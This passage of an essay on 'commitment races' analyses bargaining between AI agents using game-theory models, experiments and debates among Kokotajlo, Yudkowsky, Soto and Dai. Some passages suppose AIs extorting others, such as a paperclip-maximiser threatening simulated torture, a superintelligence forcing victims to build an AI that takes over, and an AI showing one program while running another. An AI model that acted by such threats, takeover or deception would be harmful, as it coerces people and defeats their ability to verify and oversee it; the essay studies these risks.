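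Knowing more about each other's interests wouldn't necessarily help. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, one agent may regard an outcome as fair and another may regard it as exploitation even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, demonstrated this with small learning systems. One of their games has these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

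| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match. Matching on B gives them 4 and 1, which is the larger total. Matching on S gives them 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. If they use a coin toss they can both see to choose between B and S, they average 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their payoffs, as Nash's solution requires. So three respectable principles lead to three different choices. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for matching on B, and 2 and 3 for matching on S, every impartial principle would lead to the coin toss.

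Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had never trained together typically still cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar agents that followed the same fairness principle, and much worse with unfamiliar agents that followed a different one. In one of these games, some agents mistook an opponent's attempt at a fairer division for cheating and punished it. The algorithms were simple and the researchers chose the fairness principles by hand, so the results show how this failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would happen between advanced AIs.

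They also built more flexible agents, each with a list of principles it accepts. Before punishing an opponent, such an agent checks whether the opponent is merely following a different principle, and if so it picks again from its list. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Flexibility therefore prevents clashes partly by giving stubborn opponents the division they want, although the flexible agent only has to accept divisions it already considers reasonable.

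### Punishing a notion of fairness

Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on updateless reasoning, put a related problem to Yudkowsky in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. A responder who follows the refusal rule tries to give the proposer an incentive to ask for a fair share. The proposer can try to change her incentives too, by checking which notion of fairness she uses and punishing her more the further it is from his own. If she best-responds, she will adopt his notion of fairness.

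Suppose B wants 7 of the 10 units and wants A to regard that as fair. When A asks for 5, B accepts with a probability just under 3/5. A then gets slightly less than 3 units on average, so it would do at least as well to ask for 3 and let B have 7. This is Yudkowsky's own formula, with A's fair share set at 3. An agent enforcing an unfair demand uses the same formula as an agent resisting one, and they differ only in what they consider fair.

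Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to adopt policies that give neither them nor their opponents a reason to try to outdo the other in sophistication. He denies that superintelligences would play as if each were choosing a level of sophistication and the higher level won $9. If they meet an opponent foolish enough to play that way, he expects them to refuse anything less than $9, whatever level the opponent chooses.

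Soto agreed that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy, and that conceivably most would, but he asked why this was likely. He argued that the idea that a policy shouldn't reward sophistication is a notion of fairness, and agents could disagree about it just as they disagree about how to divide $10. An early AI that believed most others were simulating it and best-responding would have reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky had said "Sucks to be them!" about the opponent who gets refused, and Soto replied that the refuser is also worse off, because it loses the last dollar.

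The same difficulty affects proposals to settle the matter from a more neutral position. Suppose agents agree to honour whatever commitments they would have made before they knew who they were or what they valued. There may be several natural ways to specify that position, and if A does slightly better under one of them, A can commit to using only that one.

Soto returned to the subject in February 2024, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can best-respond to them, but those others may be able to exploit that dependence. He argues that no rule for when to allow it is right for every set of starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs will therefore adopt different policies, which may be incompatible.

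Soto also argues that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make this problem easier. A more capable system gets better at beating a human at Go because the human stays the same, but it doesn't get better at beating a copy of itself. Similarly, when all the parties to a bargain become smarter, they find better ways to coordinate, but each also finds better ways to get a slightly larger share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would easily coordinate from the start, without falling into commitment races.

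Go is a poor comparison in one respect, since only one player can win, whereas both sides in a bargain want to avoid a clash. Soto allows that improvements in coordination may outpace improvements in trickery, but says this is an additional assumption. He seems right that Yudkowsky has described a policy that would work well if agents shared it, without showing that they would share it. Soto's own argument is weakest when one division clearly stands out, as an even split does, because someone who wants half of $10 doesn't have to explain why they chose that amount, while someone who wants $7 has to explain why they didn't choose $8.

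### How many refusers are enough

Refusal can discourage early commitment even if not every agent refuses. Committing early benefits an agent when others yield but is disastrous when everyone does it, so a population might settle into a mix of agents that commit early and agents that don't.

Suppose agents meet in random pairs to divide 10 units. Some have committed to demanding 8, and the rest wait and adjust to whomever they meet. Their payoffs are:

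| | Meets a committed agent | Meets one that waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed agent gets** | 0 | 8 |
| **Waiting agent gets** | 2 | 5 |

Let *x* be the fraction of agents that have committed. A committed agent averages 8(1 − *x*), and a waiting agent averages 2*x* + 5(1 − *x*), or 5 − 3*x*. These are equal when *x* is 0.6. Committing yields more when *x* is below 0.6 and waiting yields more when it is above, so the population settles at 60% committed. At that point, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of meetings end in a clash. Everyone averages 3.2, though they would each get 5 if they all waited.

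Now suppose each side loses 10 in a clash instead of getting nothing. A committed agent then averages 8(1 − *x*) − 10*x*, which matches the waiting agent's average when *x* is 0.2. Only 4% of meetings end in a clash, and the average payoff rises to 4.4. Making clashes worse leaves the agents better off because it discourages them from committing. If each side lost 100, fewer than one meeting in a thousand would end in a clash. This is reassuring only when the agents bear the losses themselves and judge them correctly. A clash between powerful AIs could also harm people who had no part in the bargain.

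The model can also include refusers, who never yield to a demand for 8 but will split evenly with anyone else. If a fraction *r* of agents are refusers and nobody has committed yet, the first agent to commit averages 8(1 − *r*), compared with 5 if it waits. It gains nothing by committing if more than 3/8 of the others are refusers. If a clash means a loss of 10, a little over one-sixth is enough.

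The threshold of 3/8 also matches Yudkowsky's rule, under which each responder rejects a demand for 8 just over three times in eight. The agent making the demand expects the same payoff whether three-eighths of responders always refuse or all of them refuse three-eighths of the time. But as noted earlier, a rule this lenient fails if even a few responders always yield.

Smaller numbers of refusers still help. With clashes worth 0 again, the population settles as follows:

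| Refusers | Committed agents | Meetings that end with no deal | Average for a waiting agent | Average for a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 36% | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 44% | 28% | 3.68 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 28% | 19% | 4.16 | 3.60 |
| 30% | 12% | 9% | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

(In the top row, the refuser's average is what a single refuser would get on joining the population.)

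Everyone benefits from having more refusers, but refusers always do worse than agents that wait, unless no committed agents are left. A refuser gets 0 when it meets a committed agent, while a waiting agent gets 2. If *x* is the share of committed agents, refusers do worse by 2*x* on average, or by 12*x* if a refuser loses 10 in each clash. Each agent would therefore prefer that others refuse. If agents copy the strategy with the highest average payoff, refusers will become rarer as long as any committed agents remain.

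This pessimistic result depends on committed agents treating everyone alike. If they could recognise a refuser and ask it for only half, the refuser would benefit from its own policy, as it does in the earlier comparison with agents that adapt. If they can't see its policy, the refuser bears all the losses from refusing but shares the benefit with everyone else.

The model also assumes that the mixture has time to settle, or that agents correctly estimate how many others have committed. By contrast, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) doesn't assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, converge on a decision theory, or reach an equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to the others.

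Without that assumption, the results can be much worse or much better. In the version of the model with no refusers and no extra penalty for clashes, suppose everyone believes 30% of agents have committed. Each then expects 5.6 from committing and 4.1 from waiting, so they all commit and every meeting ends in a clash. If they all believe 70% have committed, each expects 2.4 from committing and 2.9 from waiting, so they all wait and never clash. Reasoning alike therefore isn't enough to keep agents safe. They may all make the same mistake, and those that have committed can't correct it afterwards.

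### Who the other agents will be

Evolutionary models give some reason to expect many agents to insist on about half. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a game in which two players each demand 3, 5 or 7 units out of 10, and do badly if their demands exceed the total. A population in which everyone demands 5 is more likely to evolve than one with unequal demands. For example, if a third of players start with each demand and incompatible demands earn nothing, players who demand 3 always get it, those who demand 5 succeed two times in three and average 3.33, and those who demand 7 succeed one time in three and average 2.33.

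DiGiovanni accepts that fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he thinks evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric division. But depending on where it starts, a population in the same game can also settle with three-sevenths of players demanding 3 and the rest demanding 7. Everyone then averages 3, about a third of meetings fail, and a newcomer who demands 5 averages only 2.14.

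*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1997) presents a model closer to a commitment race. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect their opponent to do. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. So stubbornness can produce fairness when greedy agents keep meeting others who won't give way. The model assumes that agents may recognise each other's strategies, which the refusers in the population model couldn't count on. When the environment is noisy enough, sophisticated agents survive, but greedy agents then spread by exploiting their flexibility, and some bargains fail. Later simulations of a similar population, in which agents copied successful strategies, produced repeated periods of disagreement and large departures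 from an equal split.

AIs might acquire their bargaining habits in a similar way, from training or from human culture. Kokotajlo thinks realistic agents won't start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way, and that they will probably have inherited or learned some defences against exploitation. He also thinks agents who understand commitment races will tend to move away from narrow consequentialism, because they will see how badly it serves them. An agent that expects to meet many others with such defences has much less reason to make aggressive commitments, which would mostly waste its resources and get it into fights.

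As one possible defence, Kokotajlo imagines an ordinary maximising agent that has a built-in test for whether it is being exploited and avoids actions that fail the test. This defence depends heavily on the quality of the test. An adversary might find a form of exploitation that the test misses, or the test might be so crude that the agent turns down good deals.

DiGiovanni objected that this defence works best against exploiters who best-respond. Other agents might commit just as firmly to not compromising, reasoning that agents who compromise lose bargaining power. But he suspected that an agent would want to do this only if it had quite extreme values and little to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that both would-be exploiters and those who want to resist them have an incentive to commit first. He suspected that various differences between the two groups favour fairness overall, but he wasn't confident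 that they are enough to dissolve the problem.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is more doubtful. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai also finds it plausible that everyone will try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can, or that there will be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the basic issue either, and had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

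Kokotajlo suggested in response that a wise person with good tools, or perhaps even most ordinary people, might handle a world of diverse agents better than any of the simple algorithms that decision theorists study. If so, an AI might refuse unfair demands sensibly, as people do, without anyone being able to write down the principle it follows. That would make Dai's theoretical doubt less worrying, but it would also make it hard to check in advance how the AI would behave.

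But Dai doesn't think people are a good model. He pointed out that many of them give in to empty threats, such as threats of hell, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. Most philosophers also seem to have the intuitions that support causal decision theory, which recommends accepting a $1 offer. AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better, and they could be worse because future threats may be very unlike anything human instincts evolved to handle.

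Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at this, but noted that human society still mostly functions. If AIs were only as competent as people, he would expect them to argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable government. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content to benefit from their labour, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo conceded that there are important differences like this. In most of the scenarios where he imagines AI leading to terrible conflict, the AIs either defer to people or are narrow consequentialists that people have built, knowingly or not.

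The people who build AIs therefore have some influence over how many refusers there will be. DiGiovanni worries that they will lock bad decisions about commitments into early systems. For example, he thinks they should avoid training an AI to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards. He would rather add fallback procedures that, according to his research agenda, don't require agents to agree on what counts as fair, though he warns that nothing guarantees AIs will adopt them.

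## Commitments that others cannot see or verify

Refusing a committed demand can leave an agent much worse off, but the demand has no effect on an agent that doesn't know about it. Some critics therefore dispute the premise that others find out about a commitment in time to respond to it.

### Chicken with a blindfold

One reader of *The Commitment Races problem* complained that Kokotajlo had ignored communication. A driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, the reader argued, an AI has no reason to make itself updateless unless it expects others to notice, and those others can decide not to look.

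A blindfolded driver can't see whether the other driver has thrown out his wheel, so she has to act on what she already believed. With the payoffs used earlier, she does better to dare if she thinks the chance that he will dare is below one in six, and to swerve if she thinks it is higher. Throwing out his wheel doesn't change her estimate. But if she already thinks drivers like him usually throw out their wheels, she will swerve whether or not he has.

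Blindfolding the drivers doesn't make Chicken safe, either. Two blindfolded drivers are in effect choosing at the same time, and one stable outcome is for each to dare one time in six. They then crash in an average of one game in 36, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.67, compared with 3 if both always swerved.

The reader suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. The driver could then react to the other car's moves, but still couldn't see whether its steering wheel was missing. The reader thought this would restore the original game without giving anyone a reason to throw out the wheel.

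Kokotajlo answered that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. If each driver expects the other to bring a scanner, both may leave their own at home and crash. The reader replied that leaving the scanner at home helps only if the other driver knows about it. Otherwise, the driver gives up information that might have prevented a crash.

Kokotajlo seems right that the scanner makes commitment effective again. A driver with no steering wheel never swerves, so the scanner never beeps, and the driver listening to it eventually has to swerve. An agent that adjusts to what others do can lose to an inflexible one even if it can't see what makes the other inflexible.

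They also disagreed about acausal bargaining, where agents can only predict each other. Kokotajlo thought visibility was much less of a problem there. The reader thought it was a bigger problem, since either side can end the interaction by declining to simulate the other. Kokotajlo pointed out that if B doesn't simulate A, A can still simulate B, and will find that B has decided to act on her own prior beliefs.

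A blindfold is therefore a commitment too, and it works best if the other driver sees it before he does anything irreversible. If he has already thrown out his wheel, or doesn't notice the blindfold, they may crash. The blindfold argument replaces a race to throw out the wheel with a race to become visibly blind. This is some improvement, because a driver who puts on a blindfold isn't thereby demanding the larger share. But a blindfolded driver who has decided to go straight is hard to distinguish from a driver who has thrown out her wheel.

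### Bagwell's noisy signal

Between seeing a commitment clearly and not seeing it at all, there is the case of seeing it imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first is still an advantage when the other player might misread the move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

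| | Follower picks S | Follower picks C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader picks C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader should pick C, because it gives him one more than S whatever the follower does. Her best response to C is C, so each gets 4.

If the leader goes first and the follower sees his choice, she will match it, because matching gets her 2 rather than 1 after S and 4 rather than 3 after C. The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so he picks S. He benefits from being unable to take S back, because once she has picked S he would rather switch to C.

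Now suppose she sees only a signal, *s* or *c*, which is right 99% of the time. If she is certain the leader picks S, she will treat any *c* signal as an error and pick S anyway. But if she picks S whatever the signal, he does better to pick C and get 6, so both picking S is not an equilibrium. If she is certain he picks C, she will ignore the signal and pick C, and his best response is also C. Both picking C is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and it gives the leader 4. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

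Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. With a 99% accurate signal, there are three equilibria in all:

| Leader picks S | Follower's response to *s* | Follower's response to *c* | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | C | C | 4.00 |
| 1% of the time | S 51% of the time | C | 4.01 |
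| 99% of the time | S | S 49% of the time | 4.99 |

In the last of these, the leader picks C just often enough that a *c* signal is as likely to be right as wrong. When the follower sees that signal, she is therefore equally willing to pick S or C, and she picks S slightly less than half the time. This makes the leader indifferent between his two options, so neither player has a reason to change.

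Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation whenever the noise is small, and that one theory of how players choose among equilibria predicts this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found something similar for games with more players. Except in games whose payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small. In Bagwell's example, the noise doesn't have to be very small. Turocy calculates that the equilibrium with a high chance of S exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time, and at 75% the leader still averages 4.5.

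The leader has to pick C occasionally to keep his signals informative, but he doesn't have to do it on purpose. Suppose he always intends to pick S but picks C by accident 2% of the time, and the follower knows this. When she sees a *c* signal, the chance that he picked C is about two in three, so she should believe the signal and pick C. If she follows the signals, the leader averages 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so he is right to intend S. He regains almost all of his advantage without either player randomizing deliberately.

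Bagwell's result is a weak reason to dismiss commitment races. The follower in his model ignores the signal because she is already certain of the leader's move before she sees it. AIs that have just met would usually be far from certain what the other had done, so they would learn a lot even from an unreliable signal.

But the follower would benefit from being able to ignore the signal. She gets 4 if the leader knows she won't respond to it and only about 2 if he can rely on her to respond. She therefore has the same reason to want a blindfold in Bagwell's game as a driver does in Chicken.

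### Noise in Chicken

In Bagwell's game, the leader abandons S if the follower is going to pick S regardless. But in Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve wants to dare whether or not she is watching him. So it is an equilibrium for him to dare and her to swerve, without either randomizing, however noisy the signal is.

Noise removes the first driver's guarantee of winning. When the second driver observes his move perfectly, he dares and she swerves. With noise, there is another equilibrium in which she dares whatever the signal. She is certain he will swerve, so she assumes any signal to the contrary is wrong. He knows this, so he swerves and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5.

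But this makes sense only if she was already extremely confident that he would swerve. If a 99% accurate signal indicates that he is daring, she should swerve unless she was already more than 99.8% sure that he would. With a 90% accurate signal, that threshold is about 98%. So a driver with ordinary doubts about the other will give way even to a fairly unreliable signal.

Noise also makes it riskier for the first driver to commit. If the signal is wrong and she follows it, she won't swerve, and they will crash because he can't either. His average payoff from committing is 4.86 if the signal is 99% accurate and 3.6 if it is 90% accurate. Below about 86%, it is less than the 3 they would each get if both swerved. Poor visibility can therefore discourage commitment, but only if it is quite poor and he knows it.

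### How people respond to unreliable signals

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as Bagwell's. If both players picked S, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40; if both picked C, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80.

A third of the students played with a perfect signal, a third with a 99% accurate one and a third with a 90% accurate one. In the two noisy versions, each leader wrote his choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a chip from an urn of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong signal on the outside. The follower read the signal, made her choice and only then opened the envelope. Everyone played five rounds, anonymously and with a new partner each time. Another 22 students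 later played ten rounds with the 90% signal.

| Signal accuracy | Leaders picking S in the first round | Leaders picking S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Leaders in the noisy games learned to pick S rather than C, the choice Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts. With the 99% signal, they ended up picking S more often than leaders whose choices were perfectly visible, perhaps because those with visible choices got bored and tried other things.

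This happened because followers seem to have treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. In the noisy games, followers picked C after an *s* signal only 7.5% of the time, compared with about 10% when they could see for certain that the leader had picked S. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have been playing the randomized equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, but Huck and Müller had too few observations of followers who saw *c* to be sure.

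An AI making one irreversible commitment has no practice rounds, so the students' behaviour in the first round may be more relevant. Only 10 of the 31 leaders with a 90% signal picked S in their first round, which suggests that noticeable noise does make people hesitate to commit. But 11 of the 13 followers who saw *s* in those rounds picked S. The leaders hesitated because they underestimated how readily followers would follow the signal. An AI that predicted its counterparts better might not have hesitated.

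The stakes were also only a few marks, and no leader in this game could lose much by committing. A leader who picked S earned 1.60 instead of 3.20 if the follower picked C. In Chicken, the equivalent mistake is a crash, so leaders might stay cautious for longer.

### Paying to look

Often an agent can see a commitment clearly if it takes the trouble to look. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, studied games in which the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move. They found that in many standard models of competition between firms, the leader then does no better than if the follower couldn't observe the move at all.

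The logic resembles Bagwell's. If the follower is sure what the leader has done, she won't go to the trouble of checking. But if she never checks, the leader has no reason to act differently than he would unobserved.

The result doesn't hold for every equilibrium of every game. In Bagwell's example, suppose that looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the leader picks S 90% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise picks S without looking. The leader gets 5 if he picks S. If he picks C, he gets 6 when she doesn't look and 4 when she does, which also averages 5, so he keeps his whole advantage even though she looks only half the time.

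*The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2007) finds that the leader's advantage can depend on a small difference in what the follower observes. If she pays to see how much effort the leader has put in, he gains nothing from going first. If she pays to see how effective his effort was, he keeps the advantage. This is probably because she can predict his effort but not how well it will turn out, so in the second case she always has something to learn. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower decide how accurate a signal to buy, and proves that there is an equilibrium in which the leader keeps his full advantage.

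Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes but make serious ones less often. A follower who thinks the leader may have made a mistake has a reason to look at the leader's move. Real AIs would presumably make some mistakes too, so the cost of looking probably won't stop commitment races unless it is large.

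In Chicken, the effort of looking may matter less than how the other driver responds if he expects it. Suppose a driver thinks there is a one in six chance that the other will dare, and that nothing she does will change that. She averages 2.67 without looking and 4.33 if she looks and responds to what she sees. But if the other driver knows that she will look, he will throw out his steering wheel and leave her with 1. It is therefore hard for an agent to decide whether to find out about another's commitments, because looking helps if the other's choice is already fixed, but a policy of looking hurts if the other chooses in response to it.

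### What reading code can prove

Kokotajlo expects AIs to make credible commitments more easily than people do. One AI may be able to find out what another will do by reading its code or simulating it. This would give it a much better signal than Bagwell's follower had.

But reading a program only shows how it would behave, not whether it is in control or will stay in control. An AI could show one program and run another. Its operators could replace the program before it carried out the commitment. Another of Kokotajlo's readers imagined an AI that throws away its steering wheel while relying on a friend to jump in with a replacement at the last minute. To rule this out, the other side would have to know about everyone who could intervene, and the committed AI couldn't prove that there was nobody else by sharing its code.

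*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes security models in which a defender commits to a randomized strategy, such as a pattern of patrols. The models treat the defender as moving first because an attacker can watch for a long time and learn the pattern before acting. If the attacker couldn't watch, Conitzer argues, it would be more natural to treat the two as choosing simultaneously. He then asks what happens when the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's behaviour. An AI's counterpart may be in a similar position if it can see that a demand is in the code but not whether someone can override it, and it may have no chance to learn from repeated observation.

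A commitment can work, however, even if others aren't certain it is real. In Chicken, suppose A claims to have thrown out his steering wheel, and B knows that A will swerve at the last moment if the claim is false. As with the driver who might dare no matter what, B should swerve if the chance that A is telling the truth is above about 29%. Doubt about the commitment protects B less when a crash would harm her more. If she would lose 100 in a crash instead of 9, she should swerve if that chance is above 4%.

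Swerving in response to doubtful claims also encourages bluffing. If a driver swerves whenever someone claims to have thrown away his steering wheel, drivers who still have theirs will make the same claim. Once she notices how common bluffing is, she no longer trusts the claim enough to swerve, and she crashes into drivers who were telling the truth but couldn't prove it. So agents that can't verify each other's commitments may clash more often than agents that can, provided that some of them still commit.

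Delays in verification have a similar effect. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60%. An AI may still expect to benefit from committing, because the other might not have committed by the time it can see the demand.

Suppose two AIs playing Chicken each plan to commit at a random moment during the same 100 days, and each will yield if it sees the other's commitment first. If commitments become visible after one day, the chance of a clash is about 2%. It rises to 19% if they take ten days and 75% if they take fifty. Once the delay is longer than about nine days, an AI that expects the other to follow this plan does better by never committing and accepting the payoff of 1 from yielding. Delay is therefore most dangerous when it is long enough to cause clashes but short enough that committing still looks worthwhile, or when AIs underestimate it. If both AIs hurry to commit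 first, the same delay will cause more clashes because their commitments will be closer together.

One proposed remedy is to deliberately make early commitments unverifiable. Everyone would register commitments with a mediator and could secretly withdraw them until a fixed date. Before that date, each party would send its final decision in a scrambled form that others couldn't read until it was revealed. Committing early would then achieve nothing, since nobody could tell whether the commitment had been withdrawn. The scheme needs a mediator that can enforce the final decisions, and it fails if anyone can commit credibly outside it. The parties would also make their final decisions without seeing each other's, like the two blindfolded drivers, so those decisions may still conflict.

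### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* applies the blindfold idea to superintelligent AIs that simulate each other. It opens with a story set in 2050, in which people with an aligned superintelligence simulate alternative histories out of curiosity. In half of these histories, a hostile AI that wants only to make paperclips has taken over the Earth. This AI knows that others may be simulating it and threatens to simulate and torture them unless they make paperclips for it. They can switch off their simulation, but they believe that a similar AI may exist elsewhere and carry out the threat. They check the AI's code, find that the threat is sincere, and give in.

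According to the post, their mistake was to look before committing to refuse. If they had committed first, the hostile AI would have found threatening them useless. So an AI should settle on its own commitment before it simulates anyone who might threaten it.

The post's author also denied that this forces agents to rush. An AI has to finish deciding before it reads the others' commitments, but it chooses when to read them. The only other deadline comes if it thinks for so long, and with so much computing power, that others can no longer work out what it has decided. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar precaution, in which an AI keeps thinking about bargaining in general but avoids thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to. He says this may help but doesn't present it as a full solution.

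This is a good answer to one version of the worry, in which an AI rushes because it might discover at any moment that someone else has already committed. If it can control what it discovers, it can take its time. But it still has to decide what to demand without knowing what the others have demanded. The post relied on superintelligent AIs to guess well and choose compatible shares, with a rule for limiting the damage if their demands overlapped slightly. But equally intelligent agents may not guess alike, as the earlier dispute about fairness showed.

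An AI may also be unable to avoid simulating other agents. Some agents, like the rock with an ultimatum, are so simple that thinking about them reveals what they will do. The post's author thought such agents would have no real bargaining power of their own, and that more complex agents, shaped by something as intricate as evolution, would be easy to avoid simulating. A day after posting, the author was less sure, because an AI might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be vulnerable to its threats before committing to ignore them. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

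The more serious flaw, the lack of the exception for ignorant rocks described earlier, emerged three days later. Suppose B commits to taking half and refusing anything less, and only then finds that A long ago locked in a demand for 80%, knowing nothing about how B would respond. B gets nothing, though she could have had 20% with the exception.

Not looking does not protect against this, because B can think of the exception without simulating anyone. She has a self-interested reason to adopt it, as does every other careful agent.

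It is less clear that this would restart the race. An agent that made a large demand *because* it expected the exception wouldn't qualify for it. An AI whose designers kept it ignorant so that it would qualify shouldn't either, if B can trace the demand back to them. The exception mainly rewards agents that became stubborn by accident. But B may not be able to tell accident from design, because it would need to know what A and its makers had worked out before A committed. An agent that half suspected the exception existed and deliberately avoided thinking about it further might look just like one that had never thought of it.

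## The value of waiting for information

One of Kokotajlo's readers thought that agents would rarely bind themselves in ignorance. People are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can break them, usually with some damage to their reputation. The reader argued that an agent able to truly bind itself would be far more reluctant, because it could never take back a mistake. If so, agents capable of the binding commitments that a commitment race requires would be slow to enter one.

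An agent that commits gives up option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until it knows more. Whether this loss outweighs the advantage of committing early depends on what the agent believes about the other side.

### A decision about whether to wait

Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, with the same payoffs as in the population model. One of them can commit now to demanding 8. It gets 8 if the other gives way, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise. If it waits, the other commits first with probability *h*, leaving it with 2. Otherwise they split evenly and each gets 5.

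Committing is worth 8*q* on average, and waiting is worth 5(1 − *h*) + 2*h*, or 5 − 3*h*. The agent should therefore commit only if *q* is above (5 − 3*h*)/8.

This understates the case for waiting, because it assumes that an agent that waits will never commit later. Suppose that waiting also reveals whether the other would yield, as long as the other hasn't committed first. The agent can then demand 8 if the other would yield and split evenly if not. With *q* at 0.6 and *h* at 0.1, the option to commit later raises the value of waiting by 1.62, from 4.7 to 6.32. The last column of the table shows how high *q* must then be.

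| Chance that the other commits first (*h*) | Value of waiting for an even split | Commit now only if *q* is above | The same, if waiting reveals whether the other would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.63 | never |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The more likely the agent thinks it is that the other will commit first, the less confident it needs to be that its own commitment will succeed. If it is certain that the other is about to commit, it should commit whenever its chance of success is above one in four, since waiting would give it a payoff of 2.

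The threshold for *q* also depends on how bad a clash is. If each side loses 10 in a clash instead of getting nothing, and waiting reveals nothing, *q* has to be above 0.82 when *h* is 0.1 and above 0.75 when *h* is 0.5.

These figures don't help much against Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards. Such agents expect each other to yield, so *q* is high, and to commit at the first opportunity, so *h* is also high. With *q* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.5, committing is worth 7.2, while waiting is worth 3.5, or 4.85 if the agent can learn whether the other would yield. The value of waiting deters agents that doubt whether others will yield, so the argument is much stronger when some agents refuse to.

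An agent that waits can still bargain unfairly. It can find out who will yield and then demand 8 from only those agents. This prevents clashes, but the bargains are just as lopsided.

### Commitment against flexibility

Economists have studied a similar choice facing firms. A firm that builds a large factory early can discourage its rival from expanding, but it has to choose the factory's size before it knows how much customers will buy. Ruble reports in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (2016) that Spencer and Brander, in *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (1992), found that a firm able to move first prefers to stay flexible if demand is volatile enough.

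That result assumes that a firm must build either early or late. Ruble credits the economist Giovanni Maggi with a model in which the firm can build part of its capacity early and add more later. Some early building then pays even when costs are quite uncertain, as long as they can't rise so high that nobody could sell at a profit. The firm builds at least as much early as it would want in the worst case. An AI might similarly commit early to a modest minimum and leave the rest open. If two AIs each refuse to take less than 4 units out of 10, their commitments are compatible, and neither can be left with 2.

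Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, looked at what happens when both firms can choose their timing. In one version of their model, two identical firms first decide whether to invest early or wait. Each then sees the other's decision before settling how much to invest. Putting sample numbers into their formulas (a market of size 10 and a capital parameter of 0.2) gives these profits:

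| Firm | Rival | Profit if demand is certain | Average profit if demand may be 5 higher or 5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests early | Invests early | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| Invests early | Waits | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Waits | Invests early | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Waits | Waits | 11.5 | 14.3 |

(Variable demand raises average profits because firms gain more from high demand than they lose from low demand.)

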